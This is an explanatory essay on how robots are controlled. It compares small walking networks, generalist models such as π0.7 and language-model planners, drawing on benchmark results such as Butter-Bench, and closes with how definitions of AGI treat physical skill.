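Zhu describes a newer design, the world-action model, which learns to predict movements and their consequences together. Such a model can learn from ordinary video, which shows consequences even when nobody has recorded the motor commands. Runway, known for video generation, introduced a world-action model in autumn 2026. It learns mainly from third-person video instead of remote-controlled demonstrations, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026).

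### The small networks that walk

A walking robot can't wait half a second for its next decision. If its weight sits a metre above its feet and it starts to topple, its lean can become almost five times as large in that time. In a fiftieth of a second, the lean grows by only about 6 percent, so a correction made that soon can be small.

The networks that make these corrections can also be small, because they don't have to interpret images or sentences. The controller for a four-legged robot with twelve motors might receive 48 numbers. Of these, 36 give the angle, speed and last command of each joint, and the other twelve give the body's tilt, rotation, velocity and desired velocity, with three numbers for each. If these inputs pass through layers of 512, 256 and 128 artificial neurons to twelve outputs, the network has about 191,000 parameters, which is a common size for such controllers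 and about 26,000 times fewer than π0.7 has.

At 50 decisions a second, the small network needs roughly ten million multiplications a second, a hundredth of Moravec's estimate for matching one human retina. At four bytes per parameter, it takes up less than a megabyte, whereas 5 billion parameters take up 10 gigabytes even at two bytes each. The robot needs no demonstrations and typically learns to walk in simulation, where a program rewards it for moving at the requested speed and penalises falls.

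The companies that build humanoids say little about how their robots walk. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) thinks most humanoids combine learning of this kind with the zero-moment point, a method from around 1970. The robot uses force sensors in its soles to find the point on the ground where the forces on the foot balance. As long as that point stays inside the edge of the sole, the foot doesn't tip.

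At the 2026 humanoid games, two robots ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds, the quicker in 9.39, according to Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology. The robots had more trouble with practical tasks such as hammering nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026). Moving around has turned out to be much easier for robots than handling objects, although Moravec's paradox grouped both as hard for machines.

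A humanoid that runs fast can still be dangerous to stand next to. Current humanoids are stiff, unlike McGeer's passive walkers, and stay upright by driving their legs hard with strong motors. When one falls, its legs can swing freely and hit people nearby. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size humanoid. He points out that a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass, so videos of people beside small humanoids are a poor guide to the danger of large ones. The taller robot also falls from twice the height, so it hits the floor with sixteen times the energy.

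### Toyota's blind trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) examines whether training robot arms and hands on many tasks works better than training them on one. Videos can't settle this, because a company can show only the attempt that worked, so the team ran 1,800 real-world trials and many more in simulation. A large behaviour model (LBM) is a network that has learned movements from demonstrations of many tasks. The team trained its LBMs on about 1,700 hours of recordings, drawn from public data and more than 500 of its own tasks.

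The team compared three controllers with the same network design: one trained from scratch on a single task, the LBM as it stood, and the same LBM after fine-tuning, or further training on demonstrations of the task. The design can predict 16 steps of movement ten times a second, and the robot carries out eight of those steps before it plans again.

Each controller got 50 trials on each real-world task in each set of conditions. The trials were run in random order by people who didn't know which controller they were testing. A faint image of the starting layout, laid over the live camera picture, helped them put every object back in the same place. The team aimed for tasks with a success rate of around 50 percent, because a task that every controller can do, or that none can, doesn't show any difference between them.

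The fine-tuned LBM did better than the single-task controllers overall. The table counts the tasks on which its success rate was higher by more than chance would explain:

| Tasks and conditions | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| In the LBM's original training, usual conditions | 2 of 3 | 3 of 16 |
| In the LBM's original training, changed conditions | 2 of 5 | 10 of 16 |
| New and complex, usual conditions | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
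| New and complex, changed conditions | not tested | 1 of 5 |

On many of the remaining tasks, the difference between controllers was probably too small to detect. If two controllers each succeed about half the time, 50 trials of each can reliably detect only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more, and 200 trials of each a gap of about 10. The rise from 3 tasks to 10 under changed conditions is the best evidence that broad training makes a controller more robust.

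Broad training evidently doesn't prevent failures on simple tasks. The fine-tuned LBM did significantly worse on one simulated task in each set of conditions. Under the usual conditions, it succeeded in turning a cup upside down in only 33.5 percent of 200 attempts, and in 89 attempts the arm never left its starting position.

In simulation, a fine-tuned large behavior model (LBM) needed less than 30 percent of the task's demonstrations to match a single-task controller trained from scratch. In a real breakfast-table task, the single-task controller trained on all the demonstrations never finished, and an LBM fine-tuned on 15 percent of them made more progress.

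But someone has to collect the 1,700 hours of data first. If a new task takes ten hours of demonstrations from scratch and three with the LBM, it would take about 243 tasks to save as many hours as the original collection required. A company that needs a robot for only one task would do better to use somebody else's LBM or train from scratch. The team also found that the size of the original collection mattered most when demonstrations of the new task were scarce.

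Without fine-tuning, the LBM did about as well overall as the single-task controllers in simulation and worse in ordinary real-world trials. The Toyota team later found that it had scaled some of the training data wrongly, which may have hurt the LBM's performance. Even so, the model that clearly performed best in 2025 was a generalist model fine-tuned for a specific task.

The study varied the networks' training data but not their size. Its single-task controllers used the same large design as the LBM, so the results provide little evidence about small controllers designed for one job.

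### Catching up with the specialists

By April 2026, the generalist model π0.7 no longer needed fine-tuning to match specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. Ai and colleagues compared it with versions of an earlier model, π0.6, each improved on one of the tasks by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). π0.7 folded more loads of laundry and built more boxes per hour than these specialists did.

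These specialists were refined copies of π0.6, which is itself a generalist. π0.7 also learned from recordings of the specialists at work. A version of π0.7 trained without recordings from the company's earlier tests did significantly worse on all of these tasks. The experiment shows that one network can hold the skills of several specialists, but not that the company could have skipped training them.

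More surprisingly, skills carried over to a different robot. The company had collected its laundry demonstrations on small, light arms, and none on a pair of larger industrial arms. π0.7 still folded shirts with the industrial arms in 80 percent of attempts. It gripped the cloth from straight above instead of at a slant, which suits the longer arms better. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice on other robots, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time when they first tried the same job by remote control, though they would presumably have improved with practice.

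π0.7's success rate on familiar tasks is often above 90 percent. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a new robot, it is 60 to 80 percent. Ai and colleagues admit that "new" is hard to define because the training data is so large that it may contain similar skills nobody noticed.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind extended the approach from arms to whole bodies, announcing a model for control "from feet to fingertips" and for teams of robots (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, the model could walk a humanoid across a room and tidy up, but its dexterity still lagged. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version, promising better dexterity, reliability and safety.

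Businesses still fine-tune generalist models for their own tasks. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes customers collecting demonstrations, training the company's models, testing the robot, and using its failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Actor, has a wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks with nobody in the cab. Another, Almond, took four days to get a robot to smooth the edges of small parts for the same kind of robot. Most of these machines ran the model on remote computers, and some had trouble with their network connections. A walking controller of less than a megabyte avoids that problem because it fits on the robot.

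Generalist robot models can be made at least somewhat smaller. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that Multiverse Computing cut the size of Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 by 60 percent. The smaller version runs on an inexpensive 8-gigabyte computer on which the original ran out of memory, and it scored 30.8 percent on one public test, compared with the original's 20.5 percent. Removing parts of a network seldom improves it, so extra training probably accounts for the higher score. The result suggests that π0.5 was larger than it needed to be, but these models are thousands of times larger than a walking controller, and a 60 percent cut closes little of that gap.

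### Brooks on touch

In his September 2025 essay on dexterity, Brooks called the belief that humanoids would replace human workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Companies were then raising large sums to build humanoids that could take over human jobs. Two of the best known, Figure and Tesla, planned to teach their robots manual skills from video of people at work. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while folding shirts.

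Brooks first argues that video does not record touch or force. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and muscles and tendons also sense force. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long.

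The experiment shows how much people rely on touch, but it is weaker evidence about robots, because the woman had learned the task with touch and then suddenly lost it. A robot that never had touch may learn to use other cues from the start. One of Brooks's readers mentioned another woman, born without a sense of touch, who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that nobody could find the right object in an unseen pocket of a bag without touch.

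The other main argument is about learning. Enthusiasts argue that neural networks mastered speech, images and language once researchers stopped programming in human knowledge. Brooks answers that engineers had carefully prepared the input in all three cases. Speech programs cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate them into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering. Image networks apply the same small pattern detectors at every position, an arrangement drawn from studies of cat and monkey brains. Language models divide text into about 50,000 word pieces and turn each into a long list of numbers. There is no comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch, so nobody knows how to prepare it for a network.

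This is a good reason to expect learning from touch to be slow, but a weaker reason to expect it to fail, because the amount of preparation needed has been falling. Many newer vision networks cut an image into squares and learn from data how the squares relate. With enough images, they do at least as well as the older design. But touch data are scarce, so a robot hand may need the older, more structured approach for some time.

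Brooks also doubts that robots should be learning to respond directly to what they sense, since people seem to follow a plan of small steps and use touch to adjust each one. π0.7 comes closer to this by using written steps and short bursts of movement, but it adjusts them by sight rather than touch.

Brooks doesn't rule out dexterous robots, but he expects it to take more than ten years before anyone profitably uses humanoids with even minimal dexterity. He praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a glove with a robot hand attached about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot's fingers with their own and feels the forces on the robot's finger joints, while touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact. A network can then learn from movements and touch together.

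### Holson's fifteen challenges

Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust AI, had similar doubts and turned them into a contest. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (Holson, 2025) lists fifteen everyday tasks in five groups, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. They include going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, using a key, spreading peanut butter, peeling an orange and washing a greasy pan. Entrants had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working by itself, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

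Holson chose tasks that he thought would defeat the usual training by demonstration. In his view, operators couldn't sense force or touch through the robot, could do little more with its fingers than open and close them, and achieved a precision of one to three centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel but not to turn a key. He noted exceptions, including a Toyota training rig that deals with forces and Meta's work on cameras inside robot fingers.

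Three months later, Physical Intelligence had completed most of the tasks. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains that the company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, with less than nine hours of data for most tasks. The robots, which had simple two-fingered grippers, reached gold in three groups and silver in the other two. They could not do the gold task in laundry, hanging up a dress shirt, because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

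Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. The company also describes 11, but the strict total seems to be 10 because its robot peeled the orange with a metal tool, which the rules forbid. The robot also picked up its key from a table, whereas Holson had wanted someone to drop the keys into its gripper.

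As a control, the company gave the same fine-tuning to an ordinary vision-language network that had learned from the internet but not from robots. It completed none of the tasks and got 9 percent of the way through them on average, compared with 72 percent for the π0.6-based model.

Holson was surprised that the robots had no force sensors, because he had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require them. In the interview, he explains that a camera on the wrist can capture the rubber of the fingers bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and that the network can infer the forces from these images.

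A rough calculation shows what such a camera can detect. Suppose it covers 20 centimetres with 448 pixels, the width to which π0.7 shrinks its images, so that each pixel covers about 0.45 millimetres. If a rubber fingertip gives by a millimetre under a force of 2 newtons, a shift of one pixel corresponds to about 0.9 newtons, roughly the weight of a small apple. With rubber ten times softer, it corresponds to 0.09 newtons. A soft fingertip can therefore serve as part of a force sensor, as long as the camera can see it, which it can't inside a pocket.

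These results count against Holson's forecast and weaken the argument based on robots' lack of touch. They don't test the plan Brooks criticised most, which was to train mainly on video of human hands, because Physical Intelligence trained on demonstrations through the robot's own arms. The results also fall short of human dexterity. The average success rate was 52 percent, which is enough for a contest that requires one good video, but a household robot with that rate would complete five chores in a row only about 4 percent of the time. Even at 90 percent, a robot that does twenty chores a day would fail at about two of them.

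Holson used to say home robots were at least fifteen years away, and now thinks they are at least six. He warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. He points out that Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

### Many skills without human reasoning

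A model like π0.7 can respond to requests that no reactive controller could handle. When asked for the object used to eat soup, it picks up a spoon. Clark and Toribio would call "something to eat soup with" an abstract category, and the model can handle it because its vision-language network has learned how spoons and soup are related from vast numbers of captions and sentences. The model can also follow instructions that contradict its training data. That data showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, yet π0.7 was much better than earlier models at doing the opposite when asked.

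The company's robots had never practised loading an air fryer, though human videos and outside data sets showed similar appliances. Ai and colleagues report that simply asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato would not work, because the job has several stages and can take up to five minutes. A person could talk the robot through it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers then trained the language policy on these instructions, and afterwards the robot did about as well without the person.

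A human gave the robot the order of the steps, and the robot produced the movements. Once the order was in the language policy, the robot could repeat it, much as Brooks's robot Herbert followed a route its designer had worked out. Teaching a new job by talking is easier than teaching it by steering the robot's two arms. But the robot did not work out for itself how to use an unfamiliar appliance.

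The range of tasks π0.7 can do depends heavily on the variety of its training examples. When the researchers removed the fifth of their data with the most varied tasks, the model became much worse at short new tasks. Removing a random fifth did far less harm. π0.7 mostly recombines movements from its training, and it needed thousands of examples of them, whereas a person who has never seen an air fryer can read the manual or reason that a drawer with a handle probably opens.

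These models support claim A. They fold shirts and make espresso with nothing close to an adult's range of reasoning, so those jobs don't require human-level cognition, at least where occasional failure is acceptable. But the models don't show that the jobs need little computation. No robot has yet folded a heap of assorted laundry with a controller as small as those used for walking, and until one does, nobody can say how many of π0.7's 5 billion parameters are needed to fold shirts.

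## What abstract reasoning adds to a robot

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 could cook a sweet potato in an unfamiliar air fryer only after a person had talked it through the steps. A language model that reasons well might supply those steps instead. Some language models can now solve famous mathematical problems, so researchers can test how capable a robot becomes when such a model directs it.

### Mathematics and housework

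According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Anthropic's language model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with guidance from the mathematician Levent Alpöge. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, dates from 1859.

General household robots remain unproven. Two weeks after the proof, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) described Tau Robotics, whose humanoids clean homes for $30 an hour. A human operator steers each robot from a central location, with some help from AI. The company usually sends two robots, so if the price covers both, each operator brings in $15 an hour. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

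In February, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed how well robots could do six household jobs. Robots could fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom fairly reliably in tests, and some already folded towels for commercial laundries. But nobody had shown a robot cleaning a whole kitchen, and no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad.

The contrast is partly because a computer can check every step of a proof, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A robot has to judge from camera images whether a pan is clean, and it can't undo breaking a glass. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) also makes Marshall and Barron's point that language models have had far more data to learn from than robots have.

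Tau's robots can do at least some cleaning when people operate them, so their bodies are good enough for that work. But the robots may lack more than reasoning, because an operator also contributes human eyesight and a lifetime of experience handling objects. The proof is limited evidence about human-level cognition, which covers much more than mathematics.

### One request through the loop

Engineers usually use the language model as a planner. It receives the request, a picture of the scene and a list of skills such as "walk to" and "pick up". It chooses a skill and a target, and separate software carries out the movement. The model then gets a new picture and a report of what happened, so it can go on to the next step, try again or change the plan. In the notation a = π(o, m), the action a is now a skill instead of a motor command, and m includes the request and a record of the job so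 far.

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, connected a humanoid to GPT-6 Astra, a model from the company OpenAI, in this way. The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, and the system saved images and built a three-dimensional model of the room. A person then asked the robot to fetch some forgotten medicine, which was out of view in a drawer, and to throw out a carton that had gone bad. The robot did both, but each step offers opportunities for failure:

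| Step | How the robot does it | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the medicine | the model searches the saved images for the right drawer | perception: somebody has moved the medicine |
| Walk to the drawer | software follows a route on the map | perception: the robot's estimated position is wrong |
| Open the drawer | the robot lines up with the handle, hooks it and walks backwards | touch: the hand slips off |
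| Pick up the medicine | the hand reaches in and lifts it clear of the edge | touch: the grip is too loose |
| Hand it over | the hand opens | timing: the person isn't holding it yet |
| Throw out the carton | the model picks a carton and the robot drops it in the bin | perception: it is the wrong carton |

The demonstrations are good evidence that the loop can work, but they cover only two chores in one kitchen, so they don't show how often it does. Retries make a large difference to the success rate. If a chore has eight steps and each works 90 percent of the time, the robot completes the chore 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, of the time. If the planner detects every failure and the robot can repeat each failed step once, a step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the chore 92 percent. If the planner detects only half of the failures, a step succeeds 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 94.5 percent of the time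 and the chore 64 percent.

Google trains special planners for robots, called Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning"). In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that version 1.6 did better than a general model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, at pointing to objects, detecting whether a task had succeeded and reading instruments. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports further gains, and describes the next version stopping a humanoid when a person was nearby and letting it resume once the area was clear. Most of these tests measure judgements about images or videos, so a planner could do well on them and still fail at a chore.

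### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as planners on a delivery job that takes almost no motor skill. The authors' company, Andon Labs, put the models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The robot could already map its surroundings, avoid obstacles and drive to a point on the map, so the model only had to choose commands, such as driving a certain distance, turning, taking a photo, going to a map position or sending a message.

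Six models each made five attempts at six tasks based on the request "pass the butter". Three people steered the same robot with the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Average of six models | Best model overall (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Tell which package contains butter | 43% | 40% | 100% |
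| Notice that the recipient isn't at their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |
| All tasks | 27% | 40% | 95% |

The gap between models and people is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the models isn't reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that training for robotics didn't help, because Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 succeeded in 8. But that is only four fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its response times suggest that Google built it on a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

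People did well with the same robot and commands, so the robot's body wasn't the obstacle. The models made both social and spatial mistakes. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone had confirmed taking it. Models also steered the robot straight toward the kitchen even when there were walls in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 reached it in three of five attempts, but the researchers attributed this to luck, because failed moves had let the robot drift around the corner.

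In one attempt at finding the butter, Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot 45 degrees right, then 90 degrees left, then another 90 degrees left, reported that it was lost, and gave up. The robot was then facing 135 degrees to the left of its starting direction. An ant can keep track of its heading through a series of turns like this without any reasoning, using a ring of heading cells.

Models also drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Even then, one model accidentally drove off the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them as a warning. The first Roomba avoided stairs with a few simple sensors.

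### Tests with newer models

Those six models all date from 2025. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested a dozen models, some of them from 2026, on several robots. The researchers work at Anthropic, which made about half of the models.

In one set of tests, the models steered a four-legged robot with a ready-made walking controller, so they only had to choose its speed and direction. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks. Colouring the camera image to show distances barely helped, but every model did better when each image included the robot's compass heading in degrees. Berman and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was keeping track of where the robot was.

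Planning without a camera was also difficult. Given a map of an L-shaped corridor, the models had to list every movement before the robot set off. They usually failed at first but learned the course after a few practice runs. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after twenty practice runs.

The models did far worse when they had to control movement more directly. When the best model had to choose each small movement of the gripper, it completed 5.5 percent of simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. None could make a humanoid stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the model computed each command.

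By October, results from GPT-6 Astra had contradicted part of this account. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), from Harvard's Computational Robotics Group, reports 800 attempts at 16 tasks that depend on remembering earlier events. Astra chose every gripper position and succeeded 92.1 percent of the time, with no training on the tasks. People scored 90.5 percent, but the two scores are only loosely comparable because people chose from ready-made skills that a planner then carried out. The best entry on the test's leaderboard scored 60.8 percent, and a system that paired Astra with a policy trained for the test scored 79.1 percent.

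This ability has limits. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), Astra's success rate fell by 23 to 32 percentage points, to 20 percent or less, when it had to command the robot's joints directly. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reports success rates of 27.3 percent on long tasks and 11.3 percent on tasks that require precise contact. Astra seems much better at deciding where a hand should go than at controlling what happens when the hand touches something.

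### What reasoning buys

A planner lets people make requests that nobody programmed. In HomeBody, the medicine was out of sight and "the bad carton" was an abstract description. Clark and Toribio thought a robot that only reacts could not handle problems with these two features. The same few skills also let the robot gather coffee bags from around the kitchen. This largely answers Kirsh's complaint that a household robot would soon run out of fallback behaviours, as long as the solution uses skills the robot already has.

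The evidence on recovering from errors is mixed. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a small trained policy succeeded in 41 of 80 attempts by itself and in 52 of 80 when Astra gave it instructions. The gain is useful, though chance could explain some of it. Berman and colleagues found the opposite on familiar tasks, where every language model made a trained vision-language-action model do worse. Mythos Preview too often overrode the trained model when that model was right. But on three new tasks that the vision-language-action model never completed alone, several language models had some successes. A planner therefore seems most useful in situations the trained policy can't handle alone, provided the planner can recognize them.

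### Reasoning before the robot starts

A language model can also do its reasoning in advance, by writing a controller that runs without it. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), the task was to program a robot dog to retrieve a beach ball. Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed four parts of the job in under ten minutes. The faster of two human teams had needed three hours, even with help from an older Claude model. But Opus 4.7's program couldn't nudge the ball precisely back to the starting place. The human teams' programs couldn't do this either, though a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that could.

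*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on writing programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg. Given one attempt, no model matched the 88.5 percent success rate of programs that human experts had written and debugged. Most models improved when they could read error messages and revise their code. Camera images of the result made them worse, but a written description of what had changed in the scene helped.

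*Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) describes controllers that need no language model when finished. For each task, a coding model gets ten demonstrations and up to ten rounds of trial runs. It writes a program and fits a few numbers to the demonstrations, and the researchers then freeze both.

Some of these numbers describe how a movement changes the camera image. Suppose the program uses a figure of 8 pixels for how far a can shifts in the image when the gripper moves 1 centimetre, and the can is 24 pixels from where it should appear. The controller moves the gripper 24/8 = 3 centimetres and checks the new image. If the true figure is 10 pixels per centimetre, the can shifts by 30 pixels and overshoots by 6. The next correction is 0.75 centimetres, which leaves an error of 1.5 pixels. Each correction cuts the error to a quarter of its previous size, so the program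 works even with a number that is wrong by a fifth.

The finished program also records which phase of the task it has reached, much as the modules in Brooks's robot Allen did. Part of the program is complex, because it uses a neural network to pick out objects in the image. But the robot can run the program without the language model that was used to design it.

A model can design a small neural network in the same way. Berman and colleagues let models choose the reward and the training schedule for networks of at most 200,000 parameters, about the size of an ordinary walking controller. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview produced the best networks for the four-legged robot within four hours, but no model produced a network that could make the humanoid stand up.

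A person had to rewrite the three-line program for clearing cups when wine glasses replaced the cups, but a language model may soon be able to do that cheaply. A fixed controller still can't handle a situation its designer didn't foresee, so a person or another program has to detect when it needs rewriting.

### Delay, power and new mistakes

A planner that reasons during the job is slow. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints requires about 83 decisions a second. Without extended reasoning, the models they tested made one decision every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per decision, and for most models the extra time improved the results little or not at all.

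Slow planning matters less for housework, because the owner can be out while the robot works, but it still drains the battery. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, according to Rivière and Denain. If a chore takes 60 decisions of 30 seconds each, the robot spends half an hour waiting, which is a quarter of those two hours. The data centre that runs the model also uses electricity.

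Language models also make mistakes that simpler controllers don't. When a charging dock malfunctioned during early work on Butter-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote pages of melodrama about failing to dock, including a musical. Newer models didn't repeat this. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a more recent error. Andon Labs tested 15 models on finding and following a person with a drone, and Claude Fable 5 did best. It matched or beat a reference program on four of the five parts of the job, but its three-dimensional model of the office was poor, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

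In Berman and colleagues' tests on a real four-legged robot, Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can ahead but reasoned that it was out of the way because it was to the left of a mark at the centre of the image. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. A halt reflex like the one in Allen's lowest layer would probably have stopped the robot regardless of the model's reasoning.

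## Specialists, generalists and the aims of general machine intelligence

People who build robots for one job and people who pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) can agree on every fact about two machines and still disagree about which is better. Someone who wants clean dishes looks for the cheapest machine that fails rarely enough, and further ability adds nothing. AGI means a machine able to do well across a very wide range of tasks, so people who pursue it try to raise a kind of average performance over all those tasks, usually without considering cost.

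### A sum over every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most ambitious average of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal, so an "environment" here includes both the surroundings and the task. The agent's universal intelligence is

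Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there were only three tasks: driving towards a lamp (2 bits to describe), sorting red blocks from green ones (3 bits), and washing dishes (6 bits). These lengths and the scores below are invented.

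| Task | Weight | Dishwasher | General-purpose robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive towards a lamp | 1/4 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Sort blocks | 1/8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Wash dishes | 1/64 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Weighted total | | 0.015 | 0.336 |

The general-purpose robot scores about 22 times as high as the dishwasher. But if the score for washing is the share of dishes that come out clean, the robot leaves 30 percent of them dirty, compared with 1 percent for the dishwasher. If all three tasks had equal weight, the dishwasher would still score lower, at 0.33 to the robot's 0.80. It wins only when washing gets all the weight (0, 0 and 1), as it would for somebody who just wants clean dishes.

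Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. They rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, and usually repeats the action with the best rewards so far. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but people would have to rework Deep Blue before it could play at all.

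The weights have to favour some environments because nobody can weight infinitely many equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

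The weight of an environment depends on how long it takes to describe, and an environment with a long description can still be easy to do well in. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Vacuuming a cluttered living room is a milder case, because the room would take a long description but a robot can clean most of it by bouncing off the furniture. If a room took 1,000 bits to describe, its weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. Simple robots do best at jobs that have simple solutions in complicated environments, and each of these jobs adds practically nothing to the sum. A low score is therefore no evidence that a robot is bad at useful work.

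Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K(μ) for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. Legg and Hutter did not intend their measure to describe human-level cognition, and they wonder whether people would score particularly well on it, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

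### Definitions that leave out the hands

More recent definitions of AGI compare systems with people, and most leave out physical skill. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one at least as well as the 90th percentile. Systems are either narrow or general, where "general" means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They consider physical ability something that makes a system more general, but not a prerequisite for AGI.

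Morris and colleagues discuss an exception, Gary Marcus's list of five tests, which includes working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", might also seem to require robots, but they doubt that OpenAI meant it that way, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, and gives each 10 percent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and neither earned any points for storing new long-term memories. The strongest models have improved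 a good deal since those 2025 results. Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its motors or sensors. The nearest thing to a motor skill on their list is moving a pointer quickly and accurately, for example with a virtual mouse.

A machine could therefore score 100 percent and be unable to pick up a cup. Leaving out physical skill is reasonable in a definition of cognition, but it assumes that this skill depends mainly on hardware. That seems doubtful, because Tau Robotics' household robots can clean when a person steers them. At least part of what they lack is control, which is surely part of what a mind does.

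Google DeepMind's framework handles this better. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties and include control of a body or robotic motors under the ability to produce outputs. They suggest that touch, smell and a sense of temperature could be very useful for cooking or manufacturing, but don't cover them in detail yet. They give each system a profile instead of a single total, showing for each faculty what share of a representative sample of adults it outperforms. They also warn that such tests can't replace testing a system on the work it will do, which is the buyer's point about the dishwasher.

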